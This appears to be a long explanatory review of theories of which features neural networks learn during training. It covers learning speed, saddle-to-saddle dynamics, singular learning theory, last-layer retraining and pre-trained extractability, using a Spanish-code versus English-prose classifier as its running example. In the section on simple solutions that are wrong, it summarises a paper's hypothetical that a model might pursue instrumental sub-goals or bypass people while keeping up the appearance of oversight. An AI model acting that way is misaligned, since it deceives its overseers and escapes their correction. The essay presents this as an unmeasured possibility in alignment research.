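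Linear models showed little of this bias, which seems to contradict the 80/20 split in the worked example. The difference comes from noise. In the worked example, the features agree perfectly, so many pairs of weights have zero loss and gradient descent selects one of them. In the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, each feature corrects some of the other's errors, so only one combination of weights has the lowest loss. Making a feature twice as large just halves the weight it needs. A linear model that trains for long enough will reach the lowest-loss combination from any starting point, so learning speed affects only the path it takes to get there.

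Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's availability and μ is a number that increases with its predictivity. By this rule, the network is more sensitive to a feature that predicts 85% of labels than to one that predicts 90% if the first is about 24% more available. The rule doesn't usefully estimate how much more sensitive the network is, because the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure they used.

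Availability is also hard to measure independently. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability increased with its correlation to the true label, so the measure partly reflected predictivity. In a set of bird photographs, the measure also failed to detect a shortcut that the network learned later than another. A forecast based on early learning speed would miss such features.

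### Learning in stages

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why several kinds of network, including nonlinear ones, learn in stages, with plateaus in the loss between sudden drops. They measure complexity by the number of units. A unit is a neuron in an ordinary layer, a pattern detector in a convolutional layer, or an attention head, which determines how information moves between tokens in a Transformer.

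During a plateau, the network's parameters are close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best solution of a small network reappears inside every larger network of the same kind, usually as a saddle. They also show how a large network can behave like a small one for a while. For example, if two neurons have identical weights, gradient descent changes them identically, so they stay identical and act as a single neuron. Training can then move from a saddle that needs one effective unit to one that needs two, and so on, until the network fits the data.

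Two mechanisms keep these stages apart:

- **Differences between directions in the data.** In linear networks, weights grow exponentially at rates set by the strength of the correlations, as in the earlier work by Saxe. If the weights start at about 0.001 and one direction is twice as strong as the next, the weaker direction has reached only about 0.03 when the stronger reaches 1.
- **Differences between units.** In a simplified form of attention, growth depends on the square of a unit's size. In the simplest equation of this type, dv/dt = v², a unit that starts at 0.002 reaches 1 at time 499. A unit that starts at 0.001 is then still at 0.002. Which unit goes first therefore depends on the random starting weights.

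Simulations confirmed the theory's predictions. Adding heads shortened the plateaus in the simplified attention model, while adding neurons hardly affected those in a linear network. Making all the correlations equally strong removed every plateau but the first in the linear network, but only shortened those in the attention model. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) likewise describes a simplified attention layer that learns directions in the data from the strongest to the weakest. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that the best route away from the first saddle in these networks has one dominant direction in each of the deeper layers.

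Several conditions limit how well this theory applies to the code-or-prose classifier. Zhang and colleagues analyse training only for two-layer networks, although their simulations include deeper ones. The stages generally disappear when the random starting weights are large. They also disappear when a single unit can solve the whole task, as in a linear network with one output, the usual form of a two-way classifier. The theory may not carry over to fine-tuning, which starts from pre-trained weights, not small random ones. It also ranks solutions by the number of units they need, but gives no way to tell whether detecting Spanish takes fewer attention heads than detecting code.

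Telgarsky lists two basic questions as open even for much simpler networks: under what conditions gradient descent learns features, and what path it follows when it does.

### The order of learning in language models

There is good evidence that language models learn skills in a consistent order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested copies of open models saved at intervals during pre-training, and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each of 91 tasks. The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The tasks included copying a word, changing "run" to "running", naming a country's capital, and combinations such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals.

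Every pair of models learned the tasks in a similar order, with rank correlations that averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came early, followed by simple changes to a word, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and then harder combinations. Two models from the same developer, one trained mainly on ordinary text and the other with a focus on code, had a correlation of 0.87. Models usually learned a combined task no earlier than its parts, but in 22 of 76 cases they learned it before at least one of them. The agreement between models dropped substantially when the researchers measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed accuracy.

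Liu and colleagues' implicit curriculum hypothesis is that models learn skills in a stable order during pre-training, with simpler skills before the skills that combine them. They could also predict the learning curve of a combined task from the learning curves of tasks with similar internal representations. But they took those representations from prompts that the model already answered correctly, so they were not forecasting the curve before training began.

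The speed view needs models to learn skills in a consistent order, but such an order does not show that early skills suppress later ones. Learning to copy words does not remove the error on translation, and the models went on to learn both. Testing the view would require two features that agree throughout the training text, so that learning one removes most of the error that learning the other would reduce.

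Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, offer one reason for differences in speed. Some contexts allow a single next token, while others allow many. They model a context with k equally likely continuations from a vocabulary of d tokens, and study the model's final layer while holding the rest fixed. Early in training, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution is about

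ln(d/k) − t/k

so the initial rate of improvement is proportional to 1/k. A context with ten possible continuations improves at a tenth of the rate of a context with one, because each correct token appears less often and gives a weaker signal. Ambiguous contexts also have a higher loss late in training and suffer more from the randomness of the samples. The researchers report the same signs in language models trained on real text.

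If this carries over from contexts to features, a model should learn features that determine the next token before it learns features that only shift the odds among many words. For instance, it might learn grammar before tone. But the result would not predict whether the code-or-prose classifier learns language or content first. Each feature fully determines a label with only two possible values, so neither is more ambiguous.

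### Retraining the last layer

The most direct challenge to the view comes from examining the internals of models that seem to have ignored a feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether such a network had failed to learn the feature or had learned it and given it too little weight. They took a trained network and retrained only its last layer, which turns the internal representation into an answer, on a small set of examples in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. The last layer alone can't create a complicated new feature, so a large improvement means that the representation already contained the necessary information.

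One test used photographs of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The bird and background conflict in 240 of the 4,795 images in the standard training set. The researchers also made a version with no such conflicts. They reported accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network handled worst.

| Conflict cases in training | Worst accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst accuracy, plain grey backgrounds |
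|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 5% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| None | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network trained without conflict cases mostly followed the background when the bird and background conflicted, yet it identified the birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the output for a whole image was close to the sum of the outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. This resembles the worked example, where both features contribute to the answer and the larger contribution decides it when they conflict.

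However, these networks had already trained on a large general collection of images, so they may have learned to recognise birds before they saw this task. A second experiment avoided this problem by starting the networks from random weights. The images had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder in the bottom half: another digit, an item of clothing, or a photograph of a car or truck. When the top digit always matched the label in training, the networks followed it completely and scored 0% on the worst group of conflict cases.

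The researchers then trained a probe on the representations just before the last layer. The probe recovered the neglected feature with high accuracy for the digits and the clothing, but not for the cars and trucks. When the top digit matched the label in only 95% or 99% of the training images, the probe did almost as well on all three types as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

This changes the interpretation of the experiments by Shah and colleagues, who found that networks relied completely on the simple feature in images of the same kind. Their shuffling test correctly measured which features the networks used, but it could not show which features they represented. In many of these cases, the networks had learned the slower feature but barely used it.

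Retraining the last layer has limits. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments with synthetic images found networks that failed to represent some predictive features. Even when a network represents a feature, that feature can be hard to separate from the dominant one. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst groups but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

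The strong form of the view, that the fastest feature prevents the network from learning any other, is wrong as a general rule. It seems to hold when the features agree perfectly and one is far harder than the other, as with the digits and photographs. Last-layer retraining is consistent with a weaker form, in which the fastest feature gets most of the influence over the answer. In the diagonal network, for example, the weight on the small feature grows 22-fold, but that feature still supplies only 2% of the output.

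It is less clear whether forcing a network to learn more features would help language models. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) presents a method that overcame spurious correlations in simple settings by training successive networks to extract different information. In language modelling, several methods with the same aim did not significantly improve on an ensemble of models that differed only at random. The comparison used average loss on unfamiliar text, which could hide an improvement on rare conflict cases, but it gives no sign that starvation is a major obstacle for language models.

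For fine-tuning, the weaker form also needs a different notion of speed, since pre-training has already supplied representations of both Spanish and code. The relevant speed is how quickly training connects each representation to the label, which may depend on extractability, or how easily one can read the feature off the model's activations. The view could still yield a forecast if one fine-tuned the model on language alone, with code and prose balanced across both languages, then on content alone, and predicted that the feature with the faster learning curve will win when the two coincide. This forecast would rest on measured speeds, not on a theory of what makes Spanish easier to learn than code.

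## The view that the simplest adequate solution wins

Another family of theories compares the solutions that training could reach, rather than how quickly the model learns each feature. These theories predict that training favours the simplest solution that fits the data well enough. On this view, the classifier trained on Spanish code and English prose will sort by language if the network can implement a test for Spanish more simply than a test for code.

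Such a prediction needs a definition of "simple" and a rule for weighing simplicity against fit. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for over two decades, supplies both for Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives every setting of a network's parameters a probability before any data arrive. It then multiplies each probability by how likely that setting makes the training data, and rescales the results to get the posterior, an updated probability for every setting. The claim about neural networks is that training tends to end up where most of the posterior probability lies.

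### The free-energy formula

Take a region of parameter space around one solution. Its weight in the posterior is proportional to

Z = ∫ e^(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

where the integral runs over the settings w in the region, n is the number of training examples, L(w) is the average loss per example and φ(w) is the prior density. The free energy of the region is F = −ln Z, so a region with a lower F holds more of the posterior. For large n,

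F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here L is the loss at the solution, and λ is its local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity that interests the UK's AI Security Institute. Doubling the amount of data doubles the first term, the total misfit, but adds only 0.69λ to the second, the penalty for complexity. The approximation omits smaller terms, including most of the effect of the prior.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while solution B has a loss of 0.08 and a λ of 50.

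| Training examples | F of A | F of B | Region with more of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 425 | A |
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,261 | A |
| 22,550 | 2,305 | 2,305 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 10,058 | 8,576 | B |

Compared with A, B lowers F by 0.02 per example but raises it by 45 ln n. These effects cancel when n/ln n = 45/0.02 = 2,250, or n ≈ 22,550. The switch from A to B is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in F. At 20,000 examples the odds are about e⁴⁶ to 1 in favour of A, and at 25,000 they are about e⁴⁴ to 1 in favour of B. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes such switches as first-order phase transitions, the kind that occurs when water freezes. Watanabe calls the competition between regions internal model selection.

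### Complexity as a volume

The coefficient λ measures how quickly good settings become scarce as the standard for "good" tightens. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own loss. For small ε, leaving aside a possible logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two-parameter networks. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε fill a circle of area πε, so the learning coefficient λ is 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, the area shrinks only as ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Dividing ε by 10,000 divides the first area by 10,000 but the second by only 10.

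When the data determine all d parameters, λ is d/2. Directions in which the parameters can move without changing the loss add nothing to λ, so a network's λ can be far below d/2. A low λ means that many nearby settings give almost the same loss. Each time ε halves, specifying the good settings takes λ more bits.

This volume also explains the second term of the formula. With n examples, the factor e^(−nL) removes most of the weight from any setting whose loss exceeds the minimum by more than about 1/n. The remaining volume is therefore about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of n^(−λ) is λ ln n.

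Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead perturb the trained network and record how much its loss rises:

estimated λ = (n/ln n) × (average loss of perturbed copies − loss of trained network)

With 10,000 examples, the multiplier is about 1,086, so an average rise of 0.02 gives a λ of about 22. The perturbed copies come from a random walk in which each step follows the gradient on a small batch of data, adds noise, and pulls the parameters back towards the trained network.

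The estimates matched the known values of λ in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Lau and colleagues also trained an image classifier and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated λ and raised test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. This suggests that ordinary training choices can change how strongly a network tends towards simple solutions. The true values of λ for this network are unknown, so the researchers could only compare the estimates with one another.

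### When two features fit equally well

If the language rule and the content rule have the same loss, the terms in nL cancel. What remains is

odds of language over content ≈ n^(λ of content − λ of language)

The rule with the lower λ wins, and more data of the same kind increases its advantage. If the language rule's λ is lower by 3, the odds in its favour are a million to one with 100 examples and a trillion to one with 10,000. In the earlier example, B could overtake A because it had a lower loss, but here the more complex rule has no such advantage to build up as data is added.

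The omitted terms can delay this outcome. If the prior gives the more complex rule a large initial advantage, the simpler rule wins only once n^(difference in λ) exceeds that advantage. This delay may help explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later adopts a simpler rule that also works on new ones.

When the training data include conflict cases, the two rules differ in loss as well as in λ. If one training text in a thousand is a conflict case and both rules assign 99% probability to their predictions, the language rule's average loss is higher by about 0.0046. If the content rule's λ is higher by 3, it becomes the favoured solution at about 5,600 texts, only five or six of which are conflict cases. If its λ is higher by 50, this takes about 128,000 texts. The calculation leaves out other candidates, such as a model that follows the language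 and memorises the exceptions.

When two rules both fit every training example, the mix of examples may also affect which one a model learns, since λ depends on the data distribution. *Patterning* (2026) proposes choosing data that raise the λ of an unwanted solution. In one of its experiments, networks could again judge bracket strings by counting or by nesting. The researchers found that the strings that affected the λ of the two solutions differently were almost nested or had almost equal counts. Retraining on a different mix changed the share of models that learned each rule. This is the closest test of the equal-loss prediction, though the task is far simpler than separating code from prose.

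### Simple solutions that are wrong

*You Are What You Eat* applies internal model selection to AI alignment, the problem of getting a system to try to do what people want. Most alignment methods shape the training data. The paper argues that this can fail even if the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, meaning that every other solution has a higher loss.

Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a model might need a high λ to represent them. A shortcut that handles most of the training cases could have a slightly higher loss and a much lower λ. A developer with too little data then gets the shortcut (solution A) instead of the intended behaviour (solution B). More data of the same kind would eventually correct this, unless the shortcut fits that data just as well as the intended behaviour does.

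The paper gives examples of simple patterns that could lead to dangerous behaviour. Some sub-goals are useful for almost any final goal, so a model might learn to pursue them whatever its developers intended. A model might also learn that human decisions are comparatively poor, and bypass people while keeping up the appearance of oversight. Pruning and similar methods for shrinking a finished model could increase the risk, because they trade some accuracy for simplicity.

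These are possibilities, and the paper doesn't measure λ for aligned or misaligned behaviour. The theory doesn't imply that the wrong solution is simpler, and answering honestly could well be simpler than working out what each grader would like to hear. But the argument establishes that a perfect specification is not enough for a Bayesian learner with limited data, and it shows what we would have to measure to know whether a given shortcut is a threat.

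The paper also considers the objection that trial and error has worked well enough for alignment so far. In response, it compares alignment to the history of steam engines. Engineers first built the engines by trial and error, but they needed thermodynamics once higher pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents.

### Predicting how small Transformers learn in context

The best quantitative evidence for a trade-off between loss and complexity comes from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained small Transformers in three artificial settings. In the simplest, each training sequence consisted of balls drawn from one of D urns, and the model had to predict the next ball. Each urn held several types of ball in fixed proportions.

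Two strategies work well. A model can memorise the D urns, infer which one the draws probably come from, and predict accordingly, or it can generalise by estimating the proportions from the draws so far. Memorising nearly always has the lower training loss because the same urns recur, but it is more complex, increasingly so as D grows. Only generalising works on a new urn. The same two strategies are available in the other two settings, linear regression and classification from labelled examples.

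Wurgaft and colleagues gave the log-odds of memorising over generalising as

γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

where N is the number of training steps and ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the average loss. The term ΔK is the extra complexity of memorising. To calculate it, the researchers compressed the code and data for each strategy, took the smallest file size, raised it to a power β, and multiplied the difference by ln 2. The exponent α allows for networks that gain less and less from further training. The formula's forecast for a model is a mixture of the two strategies, weighted by these odds.

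This resembles the free-energy formula, but it measures complexity by file size instead of λ, and its penalty stays fixed as training continues. So when ΔL is zero, the simpler strategy keeps the same advantage however long training lasts.

The researchers estimated only α, β and γ from the models' outputs, using checkpoints from 11 training runs. The formula also predicted outputs for combinations of N and D that they had left out of the fit. They repeated this for 72 combinations of setting, network width, sequence length and task size.

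| Setting | Average match with the models' predictions | Correlation between forecast and observed mix of strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | Rank correlation 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | R² 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement 0.92 | 0.98 |

The formula also yielded new predictions. Models with a moderate number of urns first generalise and later switch to memorising, at the step where the log-odds reach zero:

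N = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets would quadruple the time to the switch. Adding urns raises ΔK and lowers ΔL, so the delay should grow faster than the number of urns. It did, although the last two switches did not happen at the predicted times. Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted β fell with width, which suggests that larger models penalise complexity less. If this holds for large language models, simplicity may predict less well what they learn.

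These are forecasts for unseen training conditions, and they need no access to the models' weights. But the researchers knew both strategies beforehand and could write each as a short program, which nobody can yet do for "written in Spanish" or "is code". They also compared the formula with the models only on sequences of the kind used in training, so they did not test whether it predicts behaviour on new urns, which are the conflict cases.

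*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tested the free-energy formula more directly on the regression task. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the 2.65-million-parameter models moved towards the generalising solution before switching to memorising. The estimated λ of the memorising solution rose with the number of tasks, and overtook that of the generalising solution at about the number of tasks where this pattern appeared. This fits the theory, but the comparison was qualitative.

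Models trained on 362 or more tasks never left the generalising solution, although the formula implies that the more accurate solution should always win eventually. Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was too little training, limited capacity or a failure of the Bayesian analogy. Wurgaft and colleagues saw models in the urn setting drift slowly towards memorising even when there were many urns, which makes too little training a more plausible explanation.

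In both studies, the simpler solution was also the one that worked on new tasks, so a preference for simplicity can help generalisation as well as harm it.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

Developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent or a variant of it, using gradients computed on small random batches of data. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), this would amount to drawing from a posterior if the noise from the random batches were equally strong in every direction and constant throughout training. The noise would then set the posterior's temperature. In real networks, the noise is stronger in some directions than others and changes during training.

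In the two-feature diagonal network from the discussion of learning speed, the settings with zero loss form a smooth curve of mixtures between the two features. Every point on the curve has λ = 1/2, so the leading terms of the free-energy formula are the same for all of them. Gradient descent still favoured the large feature, by an amount that depended on the starting weights. Internal model selection works best when the candidate solutions lie in separate basins, but a real classifier may have a continuous range of mixtures between language and content.

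Some experiments support the Bayesian account by showing that gradient descent and Bayesian sampling agree. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) estimated how often stochastic gradient descent finds each function that fits the training data, and compared this with the function's posterior probability. The two correlated strongly, even though the posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The paper concludes that gradient descent is not the main source of a network's inductive bias. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studied a small model of how networks store features, and found that the transitions observed during training lowered the loss and raised λ, as a Bayesian transition would.

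The agreement in the 2020 paper is weaker evidence about conflict cases than it looks, because two functions counted as the same if they classified a test set identically. On an ordinary test set of Spanish code and English prose, the language rule and the content rule would count as one function. A secondary effect of the optimiser might be enough to determine which of the two a model learns.

### Measuring λ in large models

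A usable forecast also requires estimates of λ for networks much larger than those in the experiments. Researchers have applied the method to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. But in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found serious problems when they applied it to Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. With the usual settings, the random walk moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer stayed near the solution. When they pulled the weights back hard enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the prior.

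Calculating the main part of the estimate without a random walk also gave no stable value. Increasing the weight on the loss 100-fold raised the result for a typical component about 15-fold. A clean count would level off once it included every direction the data constrain, but this model had no clear gap between constrained and free directions.

Despite these problems, estimates may still show which of two rules has the lower λ, which is all that is needed to choose between them. Ji and colleagues ranked the 144 components of Pythia-1B by estimated λ and compared the ranking with how much removing each component changed the model's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.64 on artificial bracket strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

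The formula may also be inaccurate at realistic data sizes. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that although the formula holds in the limit of infinite data, its error at finite n can be enormous in networks with very many parameters. The experiments with small Transformers show that the general trade-off can hold well before that limit, but not that λ is the right measure of complexity for a large model.

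### Simplicity depends on the representation

Suppose a model has one coefficient, c, and that c = 0 and c = 1 fit the data equally well. The loss rises as the square of the distance from either value, and the model computes c from a single parameter, w.

| How the network computes c | λ at c = 0 | λ at c = 1 | Solution favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = w | 1/2 | 1/2 | Neither |
| c = w³ | 1/6 | 1/2 | c = 0 |
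| c = 1 + w³ | 1/2 | 1/6 | c = 1 |

All three networks can produce exactly the same functions, but they differ in which function counts as simple. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under a smooth change of parameters whose inverse is also smooth. Cubing fails that condition at w = 0 because the curve is flat there.

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* makes a similar point with a 15-parameter model that learns polynomials. It concludes that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise, because the explanation would have to come from how a network's parameters map to functions. A commenter replied that the example encodes several functions in many different ways, so it isn't obvious which has the lowest λ.

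The criticism limits what the free-energy formula explains, though the formula still applies to any network. Measuring λ can show that language is simpler than content for a particular network, but this is because of the architecture and what the network already represents. File size has the same weakness, because a program that tests for Spanish is short if the programming language comes with a Spanish dictionary and long if it doesn't. Wurgaft and colleagues assume a simple link between file size and complexity for a Transformer, and they regard this assumption as a crucial limitation.

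Fine-tuning makes this dependence stronger. The formula applies when there is a lot of data, so that the prior hardly matters, but a developer may fine-tune on a few hundred examples. The natural prior is then centred on the pre-trained weights, and the simpler rule is the one that needs the smaller change to them.

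## The view that pre-trained representations decide

In fine-tuning, how quickly a model learns a feature and how simple a rule based on it is both depend on what the network already contains. Some researchers therefore use the pre-trained model to explain which feature is learned. On this view, fine-tuning mostly connects existing representations to the new labels, and the model follows whichever feature pre-training has made easiest to use. The classifier trained on Spanish code and English prose will sort by language if language is easier to use than content before fine-tuning.

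The view has practical appeal because a developer already has the pre-trained model and could measure it to forecast which feature it will learn. For that to work, pre-training has to affect which feature the model learns, and some measurement of the pre-trained model has to show which feature that will be.

### How preferences change with more pre-training

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, varied the amount of pre-training to see whether this changed which features the models preferred. They pre-trained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also used the published base model, which had trained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned all 13 models on 20 tasks. A model could solve each task with either a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains "the", or a linguistic feature, such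 as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". The conflict cases, where the two features gave different answers, used different sentence templates from the training data, so a model could not succeed by recognising a template.

The researchers first checked that the models could learn each feature when it was the only one that predicted the label. Nearly all of them could, although models pre-trained on fewer than 100 million words struggled with two of the four linguistic features. But when a surface feature and a linguistic feature both predicted the label, every group of models pre-trained on 1 billion words or fewer mostly followed the surface feature. Only the model pre-trained on 30 billion words showed a consistent preference for linguistic features, though it still often followed surface features.

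A model can therefore represent a feature long before preferring it. This rules out the simplest version of the view, in which a model uses any good feature it represents. How easy a feature is to use compared with its rival could still decide which one the model prefers.

Warstadt and colleagues also replaced up to 1% of the fine-tuning sentences with conflict cases, labelled according to the linguistic feature. Models with more pre-training needed fewer of these cases to switch to the linguistic feature.

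| Words of pre-training | Share of conflict cases at which the linguistic feature took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | No full switch, even at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already part of the way there at 0% |

The published model had also trained on more varied text than the others, so its lead may not be due to the quantity of training data alone. Results also depended on the individual feature. Even without any conflict cases, most models did not rely on sentence length, but they relied strongly on whether a sentence was in title case. Predicting the result therefore requires measuring each feature, not just knowing whether it is "surface" or "linguistic".

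### Measuring extractability

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, used such a measurement. They took their measure of extractability from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Suppose that two people have the same texts, and one of them wants to send the other the labels using as few bits as possible. Both train a classifier on the labels sent so far and use it to predict the next ones. A label to which the classifier gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so

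description length = sum of −log₂ p over all the labels

Encoding a label takes one bit when the classifier gives two classes equal probability, and about 0.015 bits when it gives the right answer 99% probability. Suppose a classifier for language gives both classes equal probability on the first 100 of 1,000 texts and gives the right answer 99% probability on the rest. Language then has a description length of about 113 bits. If a classifier for content needs 500 texts to reach 99%, content has a description length of about 507 bits. The relative extractability of content is 113/507, or 0.22. A value below 1 means that content is harder to extract than language.

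The description length is essentially the area under a learning curve. Lovering and colleagues measured it while training all the parameters, so their result measures how quickly a pre-trained model learns each feature separately. Their experiment is therefore close to the test that the speed view needs for fine-tuning. The two views are compatible here, because pre-training may explain why one feature is faster to learn than another.

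The researchers fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the intended feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the sentence begins with a word such as "often". At first, each of the 2,000 training sentences had both features or neither. The researchers then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the sentences with ungrammatical ones that had only the spurious feature. For each pair, they recorded the smallest share of these replacements at which the model classified sentences almost perfectly.

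Models needed fewer conflict cases when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, models learned it without any conflict cases. For most models, relative extractability predicted the result better than the extractability of either feature alone.

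This is a real prediction from separate measurements, but Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show a causal link. Some other property, such as how many words a feature affects, could make a feature both easy to extract and likely to be the one the model uses. They suggest testing this directly by training a model on an extra task that makes one feature more extractable, then checking whether the model starts to use that feature instead.

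Their natural-language data also included only one kind of conflict case, in which the spurious feature appears without the intended one. Cruz, Pona and colleagues tested both kinds on GPT-2 in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023). They rewarded the model for writing positive text when the prompt had the intended feature and negative text otherwise. On prompts that had only the spurious feature, less extractable features again needed more conflict cases, from 1% of training prompts for one feature to 5% for a harder one and 50% for the hardest. On prompts that had only the intended feature, which never occurred in training, extra conflict cases often failed to help. The model may have learned a separate response to each combination it had seen, without learning which feature mattered.

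### One strength for each feature

The 2026 feature-strength study, the source of the code-or-prose experiment, compared many more features, 37 in all. They include surface properties such as capital letters, aspects of style such as formality, and behaviours such as lying or giving harmful advice. Some are marks that a program inserts into the text, such as a random string that appears once. The features form 666 pairs, and 663 of these allowed all four combinations that the grid requires.

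For each pair, the study fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B in both directions. For example, one classifier learned to separate Spanish code from English prose, and another learned to separate English code from Spanish prose. This gave 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the right features. Both classes used the same topics, so the topic could not reveal the label. The prompt described each passage as belonging to category X or category Y, without defining either.

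The study scored each contest by its margin, the average log-odds in favour of one feature on the two conflict cells. For example, if the log-odds in favour of language are 5 on Spanish prose and 4 on English code, language has a margin of 4.5 over content.

The study then gave each feature a single number, its feature strength, such that

margin of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

Chess ratings similarly give each player one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result. The strengths come from a least-squares fit, which minimises the sum of the squared errors over all the contests. For the invented margins below, the best fit gives language a strength of 9, code 4 and lying 1.

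| Contest | Measured margin | Difference in strength | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language over code | 5.5 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 0.5 |
| Code over lying | 3.5 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0.5 |
| Language over lying | 7.5 | 9 − 1 = 8 | −0.5 |

Only the differences between strengths are meaningful, so 109, 104 and 101 would fit equally well. The fit can also predict the result of an untested contest. If the last row is left out, the first two margins predict that language will beat lying by 9 points (5.5 + 3.5). This prediction gets the winner right but overestimates the margin by 1.5 points.

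The study tested its real strengths in this way, leaving out one pair at a time and predicting it from all the others.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of predicted to measured margins (R², where 1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Pairs with the correct winner | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Cases where A beat C, given that A beat B and B beat C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

No list of strengths would have fitted the results if the features had beaten each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. If the contests had been random, the figures in the last row would be about 50%. Simple differences between the passages don't explain the results. Passage length predicted the winner with a score of 0.53, where chance is 0.5, and topic and paragraph layout did no better than chance.

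The ranking also applied beyond classification. When trained to write cheerfully for one class and gloomily for the other, the model followed the same feature as the classifier in every well-separated pair tested. Training on preferences between answers, instead of on correct answers, favoured the same features. But the pattern held only partly when six features predicted the label together, and real training data usually contains more than two candidate features.

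These forecasts cover new pairs of features that have already competed in other pairs. A feature that has never competed has no estimated strength, and researchers would have to run several fine-tunes to estimate it. The strengths could support the view about pre-training only if researchers could obtain them from the pre-trained model itself.

### Where the strengths come from

A short calculation shows why a single number per feature should work for the probe, which is linear and uses activations averaged over the passage. Let **a** be the average activation for Spanish passages minus that for English passages, and **b** the average for code minus that for prose. If the effects of the two features add up, Spanish code lies at (**a** + **b**)/2 from the midpoint of the data and English prose at −(**a** + **b**)/2. A strongly regularised probe will score each passage by its position along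 the direction **a** + **b**, which joins these two classes.

Spanish prose lies at (**a** − **b**)/2, so its score is

(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**)/2 = (|**a**|² − |**b**|²)/2

The probe classifies Spanish prose as "code" if **a** is longer than **b**. English code gets the same score with the opposite sign, so the probe classifies both conflict cells by language or neither. The margin is the difference between |**a**|²/2 and |**b**|²/2, each of which depends on only one feature. These two terms are the features' strengths, up to a common scale. If the lengths were 3 and 2, the strengths would be 4.5 and 2. The same square appeared in the linear model of learning speed.

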